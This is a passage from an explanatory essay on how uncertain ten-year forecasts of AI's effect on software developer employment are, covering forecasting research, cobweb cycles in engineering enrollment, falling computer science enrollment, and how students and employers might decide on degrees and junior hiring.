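Liability could matter more. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 changes a week to its payment software and an engineer can properly check 50. If regulators require a person to approve every change, the bank needs 20 engineers to check them, however good its AI reviewers become. If regulators let AI approve the simplest 80 percent, the bank needs four. Narayanan and Kapoor expect norms and law to keep people responsible for what they ship. That is plausible for banks and hospitals but less so for mobile games. The recent AI laws in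 California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that build the most capable models, so they don't settle who has to check a bank's code.

Political and industry decisions could also change how fast AI advances. Pachocki has proposed that AI companies agree on limits for measures such as pretraining loss, and not cross each limit until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan also wants shared measures, but lists drawbacks of a limit based on loss alone. Lorica reports one of Anthropic's objections, that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. Forecasters can't tell from past trends whether companies will agree to limits or keep to them.

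### Occupations that don't exist yet

A ten-year forecast of software jobs also has to assume that the meaning of "software developer" will not change. In 2013, Frey and Osborne gave separate probabilities of automation for developers of applications and of systems software. US statistics now combine the two groups, so nobody can check the two predictions separately. New job titles can also spread quickly, as in the boom in data scientists, which BLS largely missed.

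Ten-year predictions lose reliability partly because job categories can change. Suppose a company has 100 software developers in 2026. In 2036 it has 80, along with 40 "agent supervisors" who decide what software the company needs and check what AI has built. Its number of developers has grown by 20 percent if statisticians count the supervisors as developers, but shrunk by 20 percent if they count them as managers. A graduate deciding whether to study computer science would want to know which jobs the forecast included. Forecasts can also change the numbers they predict by influencing which students enter the field.

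Researchers can track such changes as they happen by reading job descriptions, as Wang and colleagues did with 9.4 million postings. Predicting the changes is much harder, because new job titles usually appear only after firms have found out what work is left for people.

### What research on long-range forecasts has found

In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's best-known research, which covered forecasts of mostly up to five years, experts struggled to do better than simple rules that extended past trends. Tetlock wrote in a 2015 book that there was no evidence that forecasters could "predict anything ten years out beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

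Tetlock later tested this against longer forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, he had asked people for the probability that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked for the probability that particular borders would change. By 2022 all the outcomes were known. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scores each forecast by the squared gap between the probability and what happened. A 20 percent forecast scores 0.04 if the event doesn't occur and 0.64 if it does, so lower scores are better.

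Specialists in nuclear weapons had an average error of 0.034, against 0.057 for everyone else. They were more accurate than a rule that used the true rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in border disputes did no better than other participants (0.097 against 0.092), and errors in that field grew 2.5 times as fast with the forecast horizon. Averaging many people's forecasts helped most at 25 years. So some things are predictable over decades, and accuracy declines faster in some subjects than in others.

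Tetlock and colleagues are cautious about these results. The study had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and each spent about a minute per country. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, and skeptics can argue that the questions were easy and the period was calm. Software employment is harder to forecast because it can change a great deal within a few years.

The paper also reports that weapons specialists thought nuclear war less likely than the others did. They scored better because no war occurred, and would have scored worse if one had. Forecasts about AI have the same problem, because experts who expect little to change will usually look accurate until a change happens.

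Confidence in a forecast should fall quickly as the horizon lengthens because risk adds up over time. If an event has a probability f of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that a breakthrough, a crash, a new law or something else upsets the trend behind a jobs forecast. The trend will probably hold for one year, but the chance of at least one upset over ten years is 65 percent. Most of Tetlock's participants who gave a country a five-year risk of 10 percent or more did not raise their estimate enough for longer horizons.

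There is very little other evidence on forecasts of ten years or more. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the subject for Open Philanthropy in 2019, in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, and concluded that he had learned little from past forecasting exercises. Some forecasts were too vague to score, such as one from 1964 that by 2000 automation would include "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Few gave probabilities, and most had no simple baseline for comparison. Even the people who ran the best-known exercises apparently never went back to check their results. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts but advised readers not to draw major conclusions from it.

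Muehlhauser also found reasons not to be too pessimistic. Accuracy in Tetlock's early data declined less over five years than Muehlhauser had expected from how people describe it. In a later project, superforecasters were about as accurate a year before a question closed as four months before, which is compatible with accuracy falling slowly. But none of this involved ten-year questions. Nobody has a track record that would justify confidence in ten-year forecasts of software jobs, though the weak evidence doesn't prove that such forecasts are worthless.

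### The case for gradual change

Some things about 2036 are already nearly certain. Americans who will be 22 to 25 that year are in school now, so the size of the group that could take junior jobs is known to within a few percent, apart from migration. Nearly everyone who will have ten years' experience by then has already started working. Population forecasts have a good record. A 1980 forecast in Muehlhauser's collection put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion.

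The workforce also turns over slowly. In the earlier hypothetical country, developers work for 30 years and 100 of the 3,000 retire each year. If firms neither hired nor dismissed anyone for ten years, 2,000 developers would still have jobs, two-thirds of the original number. A fall to 0.40 of the original number, as in the compounding example, would require mass layoffs or people leaving the profession early. So far, American firms have mostly cut back by hiring less, and if that continues, total employment can't collapse in a few years.

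Many economists expect AI to follow this slow pattern. This is partly why the Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts its projections cautiously for AI. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth close to past trends, even though most of them expected large advances in AI. They pointed to slow adoption, an aging population and possible infrastructure shortages. Karger and colleagues also cite research showing that even the most powerful technologies can take decades to change the whole economy.

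The argument for gradual change is strongest where people have to do the adapting. A hospital that wants AI to help run its records has to change its procedures, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators, and better models do little to speed that up. The argument is weaker for software firms, whose staff are best able to install the tools and whose agents can do some of the installing. Stack Overflow's surveys suggest that daily use of agents more than doubled in a year. Gradual change also depends on AI continuing to need people for work that is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he wasn't surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. But if models overcame that shortfall within a few years, the main reason for expecting slow change in software would disappear.

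Even gradual change adds up over ten years. In the compounding example, output growth of only 5 percent a year makes a forecast of the total more reliable, but the range is still 1.35 to 2.19 million American developers, which is too wide to show whether the profession will grow. Slow turnover limits how quickly the total can fall, but the number of beginners can fall much faster. In the hypothetical country that stopped hiring, a third of developers would be gone after ten years, but there would be no developers aged 22 to 25 after four.

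## What can students and employers do with forecasts this uncertain?

A forecast about careers can change the outcome, because the people it describes read it. A prediction that too many programmers will graduate may turn out wrong if enough students believe it and study something else. If managers respond to a prediction that AI will replace junior developers by no longer hiring them, it may come true before the tools can do junior developers' work. Students and employers therefore have to guess how other people will react to the same forecasts, as well as how AI will develop.

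### The cobweb model

Training takes years, so students who choose a career based on today's job market enter a different one. Economists call the resulting cycle of shortages and gluts a cobweb, after the shape it traces on a graph of supply and demand. Richard Freeman's *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976) applied the idea to American engineers. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) illustrates it with the creation of NASA in 1958. Demand for engineers jumped, but new ones took years to train, so pay rose and employers complained of a shortage. High pay attracted students, who graduated about four years later and pushed pay down again. Employers then talked of a glut, enrollment fell, and the cycle continued with smaller swings.

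A fall in demand can start the same cycle. Suppose 1,000 new developers graduate each year at a starting salary of $100,000. For every $1,000 that salary drops, firms want ten more graduates and five fewer students enroll. Now suppose AI reduces the number of graduates firms want by 300 at every salary, and students keep deciding whether to enroll based on the current salary.

| | Graduates a year | Starting salary |
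|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| Years 1–4 | 1,000 | $70,000 |
| Years 5–8 | 850 | $85,000 |
| Years 9–12 | 925 | $77,500 |
| Years 13–16 | 888 | $81,250 |
| Eventually | 900 | $80,000 |

A student put off by the $70,000 salary in year 1 would have graduated into a salary of $85,000, while one attracted by the $85,000 salary in year 5 would graduate into $77,500. The swings shrink with each cycle in this example because students respond half as strongly as firms do. If students responded more strongly than firms, each swing would be larger than the one before.

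Since 2022, firms have cut hiring of young developers rather than their pay, which has barely moved. The salary column is therefore best read as a measure of general job prospects.

### Do students look ahead?

Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, doubted that students are so shortsighted. In their model, the number of new engineering students depends on how much students expect to earn over a career compared with other professions. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, which discusses an earlier version of the paper, reports that Ryoo and Rosen tried several assumptions about how students form those expectations, including that students consider only current pay, which produced cobwebs. They concluded that students look ahead. For example, full engineering classes put freshmen off, because they will later compete with the students in those classes.

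In the worked example, if students foresaw the eventual salary of $80,000, 900 a year would enroll from the start. The salary would still be $70,000 for four years, but it would then rise to $80,000 and stay there.

Freeman's version also fits the history. In a 1988 thesis, Syverson extended it to 1986 and found that it tracked engineering enrollment accurately. In both models, students respond strongly to career prospects, but the models differ in how well students anticipate changes. Looking ahead helps only if those changes can be predicted. According to the National Academies, turning points are much harder to forecast than trends and often show up in the data only years later. Students in 2026 can try to forecast how AI will affect demand for developers in 2030, but professional forecasters disagree widely about it.

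Immigration also weakens the cycle. Firms can recruit foreign engineers within about a year, according to the National Academy of Engineering, so they don't have to wait for a new class to graduate. In *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists*, Bound, Braga and colleagues simulated a market in which US firms could hire no more foreign computer scientists in 2004 than in 1994. Wages would have been 2.8 to 3.8 percent higher, and 7.0 to 13.6 percent more Americans would have worked in the field. An American student therefore can't count on a small graduating class to create a shortage.

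### Computer science enrollment

Computer science enrollment in the United States has already been through one full boom and bust. After the technology crash of 2000 to 2002, the number of new computer science majors at research universities roughly halved by 2007. Bachelor's degrees in computing peaked at about 59,000 in 2004, fell to about 38,000 in 2009 and passed 100,000 a year by 2021. Students who enrolled near the bottom, around 2006, graduated shortly before a decade of strong growth in developer jobs. The cobweb model predicts this kind of good luck, although smartphones and cloud computing probably helped these students more than small graduating classes did.

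Computer science enrollment is falling again. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* follows 83 university departments that have reported every year since 2020. These departments enrolled 12.9 percent fewer new computer science majors in 2025, down from 23,712 to 20,664, which was still 19 percent above the 2020 level. They also awarded a record 32,266 bachelor's degrees, 12.8 percent more than the year before, because those graduates had enrolled during the boom. The supply of graduates peaked while firms were hiring fewer beginners. The Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026) attributes part of the field's high graduate unemployment to these large classes.

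The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) covers far more colleges. In fall 2026, enrollment in computer and information science fell 12.4 percent at four-year colleges, 12.3 percent at two-year colleges and 10.4 percent in graduate programs, while total undergraduate enrollment rose 0.6 percent. The decline at four-year colleges seems to be getting steeper, since it was 8.4 percent in the spring, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026). The fall figures are preliminary, and visa problems explain some of the drop in graduate programs, where many students come from abroad.

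Some students are moving to related subjects. At MIT, The Tech (2025) reported that a major in AI and decision making grew from 37 students in 2022 to 372 in 2025. Across all the computing fields in the Taulbee survey, new bachelor's majors rose 1.2 percent in 2025, though that total includes more departments. Switching majors may not help students much in the job market, since ads for junior workers with AI skills fell sharply between 2022 and 2024.

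It's unclear how much of the decline is a reaction to AI. *Computer Science Has Hit Its High Water Mark* (Wilkie-Rogers, 2026), from the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs, reports that students are moving toward majors with rising salary premiums, such as finance and mechanical engineering, which is the behavior Freeman described. Only 80 of the high school students surveyed in *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) answered a question about whether generative AI had changed their thoughts about studying computing. About 11 percent said it had made them more interested and 10 percent less interested. Comparable national enrollment figures from outside the United States are scarce, so the American decline may not be typical.

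The smaller classes will start graduating around 2029. Whether their size helps them depends on how many jobs remain. If 100 graduates compete for 80 junior jobs, there are 1.25 graduates per job. If the number of graduates then falls 13 percent and the number of jobs falls 20 percent, 87 graduates compete for 64 jobs, or 1.36 per job, and finding work becomes harder.

### How quickly technical skills lose value

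Students also need to know how long their skills will last. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) compared millions of American job ads from 2007 and 2019. In 2019, 47 percent of ads for computer and mathematical jobs asked for at least one skill that had been absent or very rare in 2007, compared with less than 20 percent in education and law. About 16 percent of computing ads from 2007 listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019, such as Adobe Flash, once a common tool for web animation. Experienced workers needed new skills too, since ads for technical jobs requiring 12 or more years of experience asked for them about as often as ads for entry-level jobs did.

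Deming and Noray model pay as a race between learning and obsolescence:

pay in year t = w × (H + (t − 1) × a) × (1 − Δ)^(t−1)

Here w is the career's rate of pay, H is the skill a person brings from college, a is what they learn each year, and Δ is the share of job tasks that are new each year. If two careers have the same H and a, the pay gap between them changes only because their Δ differs. In Deming and Noray's data, computer science and engineering majors earned about 45 percent more than other graduates early in their careers and 33 percent more at age 50. That decline would occur if Δ were only a third of a percentage point higher in their careers than in other graduates' careers. If AI widened the difference to two points a year, the 45 percent premium would disappear in about 18 years.

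That calculation assumes people can't keep up, and later evidence suggests that they can. Deming and Noray's main comparison used people of different ages surveyed in the same years, so their 50-year-olds had graduated in the 1980s and may have had a smaller premium all along. *College Majors and Earnings Growth*, a Census Bureau working paper, followed the same workers over time and found that computer science and engineering majors' earnings grew as fast as other majors' or faster. Deming and Noray also cite a study of what happened after Apple dropped support for Flash. Demand for the skill collapsed quickly, but programmers learned other skills, so their wages didn't suffer. There is strong evidence that technical skills go out of date, but only weak evidence that this lowers earnings over a career.

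Past upheavals also favored newcomers. Deming and Noray found that when personal computers spread in the 1980s, the premium for young workers in technical jobs, relative to older ones, rose from about zero to between 18 and 24 percent. AI has so far reduced young developers' employment instead. One likely reason is that colleges in the 1980s taught new skills that older workers lacked, whereas AI can now do much of what colleges teach.

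*Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) comes closest to testing skill decay for AI. Its model divides experience into tacit knowledge, which AI makes more valuable, and routines tied to older technology, which AI makes obsolete. The gain can outweigh the loss early in a career and fall short of it later. The paper estimates a change of this kind in how pay rises with experience, and the result holds when the pay curve is allowed to take other shapes. But it measures potential experience, roughly the years since leaving school, so it doesn't show which skills lost value. It's also too early to know how today's beginners will fare over a career.

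### Choosing a degree

Even if ten-year forecasts of software jobs deserve little trust, students can still compare software with what they would study instead. Cooper's *Should you still major in computer science?* reports that the median early-career computer science major earned $90,000 in 2024, compared with $55,000 for all recent graduates. Techstrong.it gives the New York Fed's unemployment rates for that year as 7.0 percent for computer science majors and 4.2 percent for all recent graduates, a difference that cancels only a small part of the pay advantage. However, the salaries cover only people who found work, and the data are from before coding agents became common. Newer evidence is mixed. Wilkie-Rogers finds the starting premium shrinking toward that of other technical majors, while Fore (2026) reports projected starting pay of about $81,000 for the class of 2026.

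Whether a computer science degree pays more depends heavily on the alternative. Suppose a developer job pays $90,000 and a computer science graduate who fails to get one earns $45,000. Computer science then pays more on average than a degree that reliably leads to $55,000 if the chance of getting a developer job is above 22 percent. If the other degree reliably leads to $75,000, the chance has to be above 67 percent.

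Few alternatives to software are safe from AI. A study of US wages since 2022, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), found that by 2026 wages were about 8 percent lower in occupations fully exposed to AI than in those with no exposure, other things equal. It also found that college graduates work disproportionately in exposed occupations. The study doesn't establish that AI caused the wage gap, but a student who leaves software for accounting still moves from one highly exposed occupation to another. Nursing is less exposed, but enrollment in health majors at four-year colleges rose 6.2 percent in fall 2026, so a cobweb cycle of shortages and gluts could form there too.

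Uncertainty also raises the value of choices that are easy to reverse. In a hypothetical example, a narrow software degree leads to earnings of $100,000 if demand for developers stays strong and $40,000 if it collapses, while a broader combination, such as computing with biology or accounting, leads to $90,000 or $70,000. The narrow degree has higher average earnings only if the chance of strong demand is above 75 percent. Students can also keep options open by delaying the choice of major, taking early courses that count toward several degrees, or trying an internship before committing. They no longer need to major in AI to study it. Fortune (2026) reports that the University of Florida offers more than 200 AI-related courses across all 16 of its colleges.

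Students who choose flexibility tend to give up some earnings, and some people think they give up too much. Deming and Noray found that earnings in most other majors never quite catch up with those in computer science and engineering, and the Census Bureau paper makes specializing look even better. Cooper argues that the degree still pays. Someone who expects AI to do most office work within ten years would reject this comparison, and might prefer short courses and early paid work to any four-year degree.

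### Deciding whether to keep hiring juniors

For an employer, training a junior is partly insurance against needing senior engineers later. Suppose a firm loses $100,000 in net training expenses on a junior who leaves or turns out not to be needed as a senior. If the junior stays and is needed, the firm saves $300,000 by not having to recruit an outsider and wait for them to learn its systems. If q is the chance of that second outcome, hiring the junior pays off when 300,000 × q is more than 100,000 × (1 − q), which means q above 25 percent.

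If half of juniors leave before becoming senior, a firm should hire them only if it sees at least a 50 percent chance of needing seniors. If it can keep 80 percent of them, a 31 percent chance is enough. Retention therefore matters as much as the forecast about AI, and the firm has more control over it. An uncertain firm should usually hire a few juniors each year, because it is less likely to need the tenth than the first and can stop hiring at any time.

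The enrollment figures are a reason to start now. If Wilkie-Rogers is right that computer science graduations peak with the class of 2026, firms that wait until 2030 will have fewer new graduates to choose from. Ryoo and Rosen's work suggests students would return to the field if hiring recovered, but they would take about four years to graduate. Waiting is less risky for employers that can recruit from abroad or from other technical occupations, as firms do in Bound and colleagues' model.

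Hiring juniors as insurance isn't worthwhile for every employer. A startup with 18 months of cash gets little from an engineer who will be senior in five years. A manager who thinks agents will soon do senior work should put the chance of needing the junior below 25 percent and stop hiring juniors, unless they earn their cost immediately. Some do, and the Associated Press describes a computer science graduate who sent out hundreds of applications without success before a civil engineering firm hired him to promote the use of AI there.

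### What to watch

Most of the useful indicators are free.

| Indicator and publisher | Frequency | For a student | For an employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' employment by age, Stanford Digital Economy Lab | Monthly | Is the 22-to-25 group still shrinking? | Are other firms hiring beginners again? |
| Enrollment by subject, National Student Clearinghouse Research Center | October, final figures in January | How many others will graduate in the same year? | How many candidates will there be in four years? |
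| New majors and degrees, Computing Research Association | Yearly | Are students leaving computing or changing majors within it? | When will graduate numbers start to fall? |
| Unemployment and pay by major, Federal Reserve Bank of New York | Yearly | Is software still ahead of the alternative? | Are good graduates going unhired? |
| Software job postings, Indeed | Daily figures | Is demand recovering? | How hard will outside hiring be? |
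| Length of tasks AI can complete, METR | As new models appear | Which beginners' tasks are at risk? | How much more work could agents take on? |

These series have limits. The Stanford lab moves its five-year sample of firms forward every month, so it's safer to compare figures within one release than across releases. The New York Fed's figures by major, published in February 2026, describe 2024. Job postings data come out sooner but don't separate junior jobs well.

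Reacting to every release would recreate the cobweb, so it helps to decide in advance when to reconsider and on what evidence. A first-year student might plan to change majors at the end of the second year if employment of the youngest developers is still falling and computer science graduates no longer earn more than graduates in the alternative subject. An employer can review its junior intake once a year using its own records of how long new hires take to work unsupervised, how many leave within five years, and how many hours senior developers spend correcting agents.
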